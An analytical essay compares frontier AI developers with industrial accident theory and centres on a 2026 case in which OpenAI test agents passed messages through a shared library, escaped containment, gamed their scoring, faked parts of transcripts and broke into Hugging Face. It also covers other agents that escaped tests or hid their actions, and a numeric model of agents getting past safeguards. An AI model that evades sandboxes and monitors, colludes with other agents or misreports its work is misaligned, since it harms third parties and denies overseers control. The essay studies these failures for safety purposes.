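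*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) combines the two theories in a checklist for rating AI systems. One item is the "knowledge gap" between how well people understand a technology and how widely they use it. The paper also notes that researchers at the time did not usually guard against an AI system breaking out of its test environment, because few believed that one could. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment.

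### Complexity

Engineers choose a model's data and training method, but nobody writes the rules the finished model follows, so it can have weaknesses that its makers never suspected. For example, researchers found a strategy that let amateurs consistently beat KataGo, a program that otherwise plays Go far better than any human. Maas adds that developers may not know what a near-accident looks like in such a system, so they may get few warnings they can recognise.

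Developers may also be misled by the information they do get. In September 2026, OpenAI's internal tests of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, raised concerns about whether it stayed within its authorised limits and reported its own actions accurately, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Anyone supervising such an agent through its own reports would be in much the same position as the operators at Three Mile Island, who trusted a misleading panel light. Similarly, Williams and Yampolskiy argue that when a tool gives a detailed but wrong explanation of an AI system's failure, the result is harder to deal with than an alarm with no explanation.

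Complexity grows when AI systems affect one another. Williams and Yampolskiy mention automated Wikipedia editors that made conflicting edits to articles because their makers had different goals. Each program did its job, and the conflict came from running them together. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) stresses that accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, so a good safety score for a model does not establish that the products and procedures built around it are safe.

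Shared infrastructure adds common-mode failures. If thousands of businesses build on one model, a flaw in it can affect them all at once. Maas recommended a variety of AI designs partly for this reason. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into, hosts models and data for much of the industry, so damage there could reach firms that had no dealings with OpenAI.

Frontier AI therefore fits Perrow's description of complexity well. But Kroll and colleagues doubt that unforeseeable interactions explain most disasters. They argue that people usually knew about the hazard beforehand but social, political or economic pressures kept them from acting. If that is true of AI too, developers need to listen to employees who have already noticed a problem, as well as do better science.

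### Coupling

Williams and Yampolskiy list four factors that determine whether people can intervene before a malfunction becomes an accident: how long the AI system's output takes to have an effect, how much of the system operators can see, how closely they watch it, and whether they can correct a fault once they find it. AI developers do well on some of these and badly on others, depending on the stage of their work.

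Training usually leaves plenty of slack to recover from mistakes. In an early OpenAI experiment, a programming mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so training encouraged the text it was meant to discourage. The model produced sexually explicit text overnight, and nobody stopped it. Although human oversight failed, the researchers could discard the model and train another.

An agent connected to working computer systems leaves much less room for mistakes. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) mentions an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code. An operator can stop an agent after such an accident, but that does not restore the files. A developer can also withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, though this becomes harder once hospitals or banks depend on the model.

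Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Maas cites the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 Iraq war. Its human operators were nominally in control, but they had grown used to trusting its recommendations. Human review works better where a decision can wait, as when a court uses software to help with sentencing. Automatic safeguards can introduce new faults, as Sagan worried backups could.

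Tight coupling is partly a choice for AI developers. A developer can make its agents wait for permission before they do anything irreversible, whereas the designer of a nuclear reactor cannot make the fuel stop producing heat. But waiting makes an agent slower and less useful, so competition pushes developers towards tighter coupling. Perrow's theory applies more to agents that work quickly on other people's systems than to training.

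### Release dates and restricted information

Former employees have complained for years that AI developers let products crowd out safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead an OpenAI safety team, left in 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2025). David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026), resigned in the autumn of 2026. He described his former colleagues as smart people who try to make good choices at a company that "sprints from one launch to the next" (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). This criticism resembles Sagan's, since it blames the organization without accusing anyone in it of bad faith. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that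 its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Five days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI gave good evidence on the other side. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that on 28 September the company confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not met its safety standard. A company that cared only about release dates would have kept to its October launch. But the decision followed the July break-in and came during a wider push to slow the industry, as *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (Associated Press, 2026) points out. The decision shows that safety tests can stop a launch when a company is under scrutiny, but it is weaker evidence of what happens at other times. The resignations are imperfect evidence too, because employees who are content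 rarely publish their reasons for staying.

The conflict can also affect small decisions that outsiders never hear about. Maas observes that an engineer working towards a deadline may find it inconvenient to report an anomaly that looks insignificant.

Secrecy is harder to judge, because a developer has good reasons to restrict information. Thieves want its model weights, and details of a security failure may help an attacker or a competitor. But in Dietterich's account, high reliability organizations spread reports of anomalies throughout the organization, hoping that somebody with the right expertise will see them. An AI developer needs both strict security and open discussion of faults, and each makes the other harder.

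OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, according to a Wall Street Journal report mentioned in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). The researchers may have broken a sensible rule, and nothing suggests that a warning was lost as a result. But colleagues who hear of such a dismissal may hesitate to discuss a worrying result with another team.

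### The drift argument

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest comparison between AI developers and past industrial disasters. They identify four mechanisms by which organizations drift towards failure. In one of them, structural secrecy, the division of labour and the chain of command keep information from people who need it, even though nobody is hiding anything.

| Mechanism | Industrial example | Suggested counterpart in AI |
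|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's slipping launch schedule before *Challenger* | Rivalry between developers, and between the United States and China |
| False assurance from past success | Shuttles that came home safely with damaged O-rings | Good test scores and earlier releases without disaster |
| Structural secrecy | Informal workarounds at Three Mile Island that operators did not report | Safety concerns that may not reach those who decide on a release |
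| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees who did safety work for the regulator | Developers that write, run and enforce their own safety tests |

The last example is the Boeing 737 MAX. When its rival Airbus announced a more efficient airliner, Boeing chose to modify the 737 because this was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. The software began as a minor feature, but during development Boeing gave it more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings led to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people.

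The Federal Aviation Administration was supposed to check Boeing's work, but Boeing employees acting as the agency's representatives did much of the safety analysis. When the agency's engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. Kroll and colleagues add that Boeing pointed to the software's good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version differed in important ways. An AI developer would make a similar mistake if it argued that a much more capable model was safe because the previous one had caused no trouble.

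The comparison is strongest on oversight, since developers still largely decide for themselves which tests a model must pass. But outside oversight of AI is only beginning, so "erosion" fits it less well than it fits aviation, where the regulator had decades of experience and legal authority to lose. Barkett and colleagues recognise this difference, and warn that where no mature standard exists, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. When a developer publishes a safety framework, outsiders at least have something to compare its conduct with.

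Their evidence on production pressure is weaker. They write that the burden of proof at AI developers has shifted to those who urge caution, as it had at NASA. But the works they cite are general ones on AI risk, competition and cooperation, including the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. None examines a release decision inside a company, and in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, the people urging caution evidently won.

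Barkett and colleagues give good reasons to look for drift at AI developers, but they do not establish that it is happening. They accept that resignations and revised safety policies might come from either drift or organizations learning under difficult conditions, and they suggest comparing policy revisions over time to tell which. They concede that Vaughan's idea came from physical engineering, where investigators can inspect a damaged part, and that AI companies know far more about their risks than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They also admit that they treat companies and governments as much the same.

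### Measured against high reliability

The Berkeley research offers a more demanding test, because it describes what very safe organizations do as well as what unsafe ones neglect.

| Condition | Do frontier developers meet it? |
|---|---|
| Nearly full technical knowledge of the system | No |
| No reliance on trial and error where failure could be severe | No, at least at OpenAI |
| Several independent safeguards | Partly: developers use several, but these may share weaknesses |
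| An active search for failures that have not happened yet | Partly: testers attack models before release, but cannot try everything |
| Leaders who put safety first | Disputed |
| Authority for any employee to halt dangerous work | Outsiders cannot tell |
| Regular practice in handling surprises | Outsiders cannot tell |

Robinson most sharply criticizes OpenAI's reliance on trial and error. Under a policy it calls iterative deployment, OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. Robinson wrote that this policy "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny) and that the failures were growing as AI systems became more capable. He wants layers of backup and slow, careful planning, as at a nuclear power plant.

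In defence of OpenAI, most software becomes reliable through trial and error, and small public failures can reveal faults that no laboratory test would find. Whether this method is reasonable depends on the worst failure it might produce. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that AI developers often work like consumer software companies, whose failures cause inconvenience. That approach is much better suited to a chatbot that might recommend a bad restaurant than to an agent that can break into other companies' computers.

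The safeguards are also less independent than they appear. A developer may train one model to refuse dangerous requests, use a second to filter its answers, and use a third to monitor its actions. If all three learned from similar data, the same unusual input might cause all of them to fail. Dietterich recommended combining diverse models to reduce this risk. He also proposed that AI systems monitor the people they work with for overconfidence and halt operations when they detect it, but this would let a poorly understood system decide when to stop operations.

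The last two rows of the table are blank because outside researchers lack access to the developers. The Berkeley researchers could see who was able to stop a landing because they were aboard the ships. Barkett and colleagues note that organizations rarely release the records such research needs unless a disaster forces them to. A company might have excellent emergency drills that nobody outside has heard of, so a lack of public evidence should not count as a failure. But without that evidence, outsiders have no grounds for calling any frontier developer a high reliability organization.

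### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies lack the military discipline that made American nuclear forces a hard test for Sagan's theory. Barkett and colleagues describe the leading developers as adolescent institutions, hardly older than a decade. If even the nuclear forces came close to accidents, younger and less disciplined organizations should do worse. This strengthens the pessimists' case, though perhaps only a little, because discipline also has drawbacks. Sagan thought loyalty encouraged people to cover up mistakes, whereas AI researchers can resign and publish their criticisms.

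AI developers' lack of a settled engineering theory strengthens the pessimists' case more clearly. The *Challenger* engineers were wrong about the O-rings, but they could measure the damage and calculate how much more material a ring could lose before it failed. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how close a model is to dangerous behaviour. Kroll and colleagues argue that existing safety science still applies to AI, because rushed work and bad incentives cause accidents whatever the technology. They are right about organizations, but good management would not give developers a way to calculate their safety margin.

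Software is easier to repair than a warhead, which weakens the pessimists' case. In the 1970s, scientists who wanted safer warheads had to persuade the air force to pay for changes to existing weapons. An AI developer can correct a model on its own computers and give every user the new version within hours. A faulty update can spread just as quickly, but the developer can usually restore the previous version.

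AI developers' awareness of risk also counts against the pessimists. Large safety teams study how models might fail, and several companies discuss the dangers in public. But people who are aware of risk can still miss a particular fault. Kroll and colleagues describe a medical model whose developers were explicitly worried about bias. The developers used past health costs to estimate how ill patients were. In the United States, Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs.

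An AI agent can look for gaps in its safeguards, and this is the difference that most favours the pessimists. Engineers often picture safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring only when the holes happen to line up. Kroll and colleagues already object that real failures are not random. The picture is even less accurate for an agent pursuing a task, because the agent can try one approach after another until something works.

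Suppose an agent faces three safeguards, and each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past any one of them. If the agent had to get past all three in a single attempt, it would need a million attempts on average. If it can keep its progress after getting past each safeguard, it needs about 100 attempts for each, or 300 in total.

All those attempts also give people a chance to catch it. If monitoring detects a fraction *d* of failed attempts, and someone stops the agent at the first detection, its chance of getting past one safeguard is

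0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99*d*)

If monitoring detects 1 per cent of failed attempts, the agent would get past all three safeguards about 13 per cent of the time, but that falls to about 0.08 per cent if monitoring detects 10 per cent. Even mediocre monitoring can therefore be very effective against a persistent agent, but only if somebody acts on the alerts.

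## How did OpenAI handle the warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face?

OpenAI's staff noticed unauthorised activity by its agents at least three times in the six weeks before the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Each time the agents carried on or soon started again. The *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, gives the fullest account of what people at the company saw and decided.

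The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran the test with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. To contain the agents, it gave each one a separate simulated computer with no direct access to the internet or to other agents. It let them download software they needed from an internal library that many tests and training runs shared. The agents still found ways to communicate with one another, and some eventually left the test environment and reached other companies' systems.

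### Six weeks of warnings

Agents began leaving notes for one another in May, during training, when some of them lacked a file their task required. Late that month, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and also saw unauthorised internet access. OpenAI does not say whom the team told.

Because training continued, the delay was more harmful than it may have seemed. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident, it found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during the run because training had reinforced them. A model in training can learn from every forbidden shortcut that works, whereas NASA's O-rings did not become more dangerous each time a shuttle returned safely.

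On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the shared library as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI does not explain this advice, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company published none of its employees' reasoning. Perhaps the responders expected such alerts during a hacking test. Agents had gained administrator control of the library the day before the alert, but OpenAI did not discover this until 5 July.

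They discovered it because the agents had overloaded the library, which stopped working late on 4 July. Responders took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness they had found and put a rebuilt version into service. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents were communicating again and had regained internet access.

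The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July and went to the police before it knew who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests within six hours. The next day its responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after it was broken into, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July.

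The alert on 19 July was a response to what agents were doing to OpenAI's own systems, not to the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of 29 September, which reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months before the break-in. They worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The reporters saw these messages, but they relied on the employees for the claim that OpenAI added no further security measures.

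This is the clearest evidence of production pressure in the case. It does not show whether the executives knew they were accepting a serious risk or thought the risk was ordinary, as the NASA managers did in Vaughan's account.

OpenAI has been slightly inconsistent about how much it should have noticed. Its technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary it published the same day, uses "should" instead of "could".

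### What the outside investigators were allowed to study

OpenAI also invited three outside researchers to examine how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

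About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. Although agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, most of those on the board at its height joined in, and a few refused.

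Many of the agents had impossible tasks. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had already worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, so they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's scoring did not check whether answers looked legitimate, so the attack could not have improved their results.

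The impossible tasks were a hazard that someone could have spotted in advance. ExploitGym had estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs could not be attacked in the intended way, and OpenAI looked into such claims in its investigation after the break-in. This supports Kroll and colleagues' view that people often know about a hazard before an accident, even when the accident surprises them.

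Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions clearly limited each agent to one specified weakness and warned that using another method would mean failure. If so, vague instructions do not explain what happened. The warning may have encouraged agents to hide their methods, since they spent much of their effort trying to fool the scoring.

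The investigators had serious limits on what they could study. They agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions about the agents' behaviour. Six closely matched questions the investigators had proposed in an earlier article, and OpenAI asked them to add the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI alone set the period, 26 June to 13 July, which began after the warning in late May. Nearly all their evidence came from the last week of that period. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards had worked, how OpenAI had conducted its own investigation or whether its remedies were adequate. Nobody outside the company has investigated why people let the tests continue, which is what an organization theorist would most want to know.

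The investigators also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they wrote. They state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they mention it. Their first visit was planned to last two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them fuller data. Their understanding of the agents' aims changed considerably on the last visit, so a two-day investigation might have produced the wrong account.

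The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often accepted the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. The records were also not fully reliable. People altered the evidence of a safety breach at Malmstrom in 1962, and here agents had faked small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently to test ways of deceiving the scoring rather than to mislead human investigators.

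In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) credit OpenAI for letting outsiders investigate. But they object that a company with so much at stake chose the investigators and decided what they would see. They quote Cotra's own view that the public should not have to depend on companies volunteering for such scrutiny.

The objection is weaker for OpenAI's admissions that it missed warnings, which are credible because the company had little reason to invent them. OpenAI does not say who told whom, and this is less reassuring because those details might embarrass particular managers.

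### What the pessimists can claim

OpenAI relied on isolating the agents from one another and from the internet. The shared library undermined both kinds of isolation in many tests at once, which makes this a common-mode failure. OpenAI had introduced the library partly to reduce contact with public websites. Like the armed bomber over Thule, the library was a reasonable safeguard that created a danger nobody had considered.

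The same thing happened on a larger scale when several competing developers relied on one contractor's faulty test setup. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Irregular, a testing firm, mistakenly gave a Meta model internet access, and the model broke into a real company with the same name as the fictitious one it was supposed to attack. Anthropic traced three break-ins by its own models to the same mistake.

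OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", including impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. That is close to Perrow's definition of a normal accident. The rest of his theory fits less well, because OpenAI had about six weeks to act after the first warning, two weeks after the second and six days after the third. Events moved fast only after the agents re-established contact on 8 July, and by then OpenAI had let most of its time to act go unused. More than 50 agents found the new message board within hours, and hundreds joined the attack on the day it began.

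Sagan's account of bounded rationality explains the earlier weeks better. OpenAI's security staff were trained to find security flaws, so they looked for one and fixed it. They did not ask why agents with separate tasks were cooperating, which was a question for the people who train models. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that even after the break-in, it at first regarded the incident mainly as a security problem.

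The partial repair in early July may also have falsely reassured staff. They had closed a serious weakness and reported it to the software's maker, which is good practice, and they could reasonably feel that they had dealt with the problem. Mowshowitz, in *What Happened*, calls it insane to have let the models continue after the rebuild. That judgement is easier to make for someone who knows about the message board. The leaders of the response did not know about it, and this is a more serious failure than letting the models continue, because colleagues could have told them.

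### What the optimists can claim

The agents took private code and some internal data from Hugging Face, but Booth describes the immediate consequences as modest, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The limited harm is only weak evidence of good control, because the agents were looking for information about a test and happened to look for it at a company that hosts AI models. Booth warns that similar behaviour inside a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse.

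OpenAI's response after 19 July is better evidence. It disclosed its role within about a day of making the connection. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. It also hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings.

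The company also accepted substantial delays. It paused a major kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold in late August. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) links the pause partly to how good its forthcoming model, Astra, was at hacking, so the break-in was not the only reason for it. Still, even Mowshowitz concedes that delaying Astra, which had no direct part in the break-in, must have hurt.

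OpenAI's quick disclosure deserves a little less credit than it seems to, because Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, the police knew about it, and Hugging Face's investigators had a clue that pointed to OpenAI. OpenAI was slower when no victim was publicly looking for the culprit. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

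OpenAI later searched its records more widely. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that by late September the company had informed dozens of outside parties about unauthorised activity by its models. A company that wanted only to protect its reputation would probably not have looked for more victims. But dozens of notifications also suggest that the problem extended well beyond one week of bad luck.

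OpenAI's organization and its incentives may both have contributed to the break-in. The emails in the New York Times article suggest that executives who feared an accident more might have agreed to better monitoring months earlier, so stronger incentives could have changed how OpenAI prepared its tests. By late June, no penalty for a break-in, however large, could have influenced anyone who saw the activity as a normal part of a test. The incentives became effective once executives knew about the break-in.

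One case cannot show how often developers miss such warnings. If the on-call staff had stopped the run on 27 June, there might have been no break-in and no public report of their decision. Outsiders also do not know how many similar alerts had proved harmless. If there were hundreds, the advice looks less careless. Nor does the case show that OpenAI is more careless than its competitors, since a developer that searches harder for incidents will find more of them.

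### More layers, and a rule about stopping

OpenAI concluded that it needed several overlapping, independent safeguards. For its riskier work, it is putting one network barrier around each agent's simulated computer and another around the machines that run that computer. It is also adding monitors, traps to reveal intruders and automated attempts to break its own defences.

Sagan's doubts about redundancy apply more to some of these measures than to others. The two network barriers might be largely independent if different teams build them in different ways. Independence is harder to achieve where OpenAI uses its own models as monitors and testers, because they may share weaknesses with the agents they check. The outside investigators' experience with GPT-5.6 Sol is a specific reason to worry that a monitor could adopt the agents' point of view and miss the cases that matter most.

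Extra safeguards can also make people less careful. The responders in June may have worried less because they believed the agents were contained, though OpenAI has published nothing that confirms this. If that happened, a second barrier could make the next responders worry even less.

Some of OpenAI's other changes avoid these problems because they remove a hazard instead of guarding against it. OpenAI took the shared library out of this research environment. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, which would reduce the pressure that drove many agents to the message board. Dulac and colleagues recommended this kind of simplification instead of adding more and more backups.

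Better detection is valuable but would not have been enough. Before the incident, OpenAI used automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, although the company has had the benefit of studying this incident. But people had noticed the agents three times without such a system, and they lacked a good rule for what to do next.

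In June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI has since written a rule that when a severe alert reaches the responsible teams, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, a change that would also have helped the engineers who doubted that *Challenger* was safe to launch.

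The rule seems sensible when tested with invented figures. Suppose stopping a run wastes $100,000 of computing time and a break-in would cost OpenAI $20 million. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a break-in is above 1 in 200. If 99 per cent of such alerts are harmless, the chance is 1 in 100, so the company should still stop. The harm to the victim is a further reason to do so.

In this example, however, staff would stop 99 harmless runs for every dangerous one. After a few months of false alarms, they may learn to find an innocent explanation within the half hour, especially if a release date is close. OpenAI says it will also specify who may approve a restart. That decision mattered as much on 7 July as the decision to carry on had in June. Both rules depend on how managers treat someone who halts an expensive run over a false alarm. The seaman who stopped flights on the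 *Carl Vinson* was publicly praised, and OpenAI's on-call staff would need to expect similar treatment.

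## Do AI developers learn from near-accidents?

OpenAI changed many of its practices after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Both accident theories can explain that, because almost any organization responds to public embarrassment. High reliability theorists expect an organization that takes safety seriously to also look for small failures, trace their causes and keep its repairs in place, whereas Sagan expected managers to settle on a convenient culprit, staff to keep quiet about events nobody else had noticed, and old practices to return. A deterrence optimist would expect companies to learn most from the incidents that harm them most, which suggests they would learn little from near-accidents, since these do them almost no harm.

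To tell these views apart, we can ask whether developers find incidents that no victim has reported, whether they look beyond the first explanation, and what makes them change their rules.

### Forty-four incidents

In May 2026, two months before the break-in, METR published a study of the AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or gained permissions that nobody had given them. Others made up results or tried to hide what they had done.

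This number shows that the July break-in was not the first warning of its kind. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents carried out and how many incidents went unnoticed.

On 28 July METR proposed that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. Because a record of an agent's actions does not explain them, investigators would need to find out whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned remedy dealt with the cause. METR wanted them to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases, and thought a full investigation might take weeks or months. The six days its own researchers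 later spent at OpenAI fell well short of that.

Anthropic's search of its own records gives both sides some support. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and, on 30 July, disclosed three break-ins by its models. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, its staff found some that the scan had missed, including evidence of a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

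The wider search is the kind of hunt for failures that the Berkeley researchers admired. But the fourth break-in had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic found it only because it was preparing records for an outsider. The company also used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage had flagged, so the search may have the same blind spots as the models it was checking.

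Anthropic's explanations changed too. All four break-ins happened because a contractor had mistakenly connected a test to the internet. According to a list of criticisms by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", but later backed away from the letter. The letter's explanation placed the fault outside the company, a pattern Sagan would have recognised.

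Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. This fuller explanation fits the evidence better. The contractor's mistake cannot explain why one of Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions in a separate test, where the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately given it internet access.

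### What aviation does differently

In aviation, NASA collects confidential reports of small errors from pilots to find faults in procedures rather than people to blame. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents independently of the regulator and the industry, and publishes its findings in full. Barkett and colleagues recommend AI equivalents of both. Confidential reporting would reduce the fear of blame, and independent investigations would make it harder to keep the causes of accidents secret.

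AI developers have one advantage over airlines because an agent's actions and written reasoning usually remain in the developer's records, while a pilot who keeps quiet about a mistake may leave no trace of it. Those records are useful only if they are reliable, and METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. It wants developers to treat the software that records agents' actions as critical to security. Confidential reporting would be most useful for learning what even perfect records of an agent would not show, such as why an engineer on call let a test continue.

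Public databases of AI incidents don't give developers all the information they need to learn from near-accidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that companies contribute to them voluntarily and usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning. They suggest that investigators look for causes in how developers built and trained the agent, in its task and surroundings, and in its errors of understanding or judgement.

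The scheme of Ezell and colleagues would be a large improvement, but it covers management less thoroughly than aviation schemes do. A common aviation scheme starts with the unsafe act, then covers the conditions that preceded it, supervision, and finally the organization. An investigator who used Ezell and colleagues' scheme at OpenAI would record the insecure library but have no obvious place to record that executives wanted the tests finished quickly.

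American investigators also lack the legal power to look into such decisions. Common Dreams quotes two experts who say no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face case. They want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

### Do safety frameworks follow incidents or rivals?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell learning from the normalization of deviance. A developer that is learning would revise its safety framework after new safety information and refine or strengthen the thresholds that trigger precautions. If deviance is becoming normal, revisions would instead follow competitors' moves, the wording would become more permissive, and provisions for adjusting to rivals would become more firmly established.

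Anthropic's policy revision of 24 February 2026 fits the second pattern quite well. The company had promised to pause or delay training more advanced models if their abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle, and it removed that promise in the new version. Firstpost reports that Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

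The same revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also made an improvement by providing for risk reports and outside reviews of them, and one of those reviews has since embarrassed the company. Amodei defends the changes as necessary for flexibility. He might add that a promise the company would break under pressure protects nobody. That is a fair reason to be honest about the promise, but a pause matters most when rivals are pressing ahead, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause when they were doing so.

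OpenAI's revision in August 2026 looks more like learning. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for changing its safeguards: the Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in its safety framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20 per cent. The change has lasted at least a few months. By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involved tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

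But a company may rewrite a rule because it has learned from a new model that the rule was crude, or because the rule is about to become inconvenient. OpenAI began its rewrite just as Astra was approaching a limit, so the test is whether the new limits turn out to be stricter. There was also a dispute about who would apply them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

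| Revision | Main change | What came before it | Which pattern it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped the promise to pause; provided for risk reports and outside review | Growing competition and little regulation, by the company's own account | Mostly competition |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Began rewriting its framework; expanded monitoring | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Learning, if the new limits are at least as strict |

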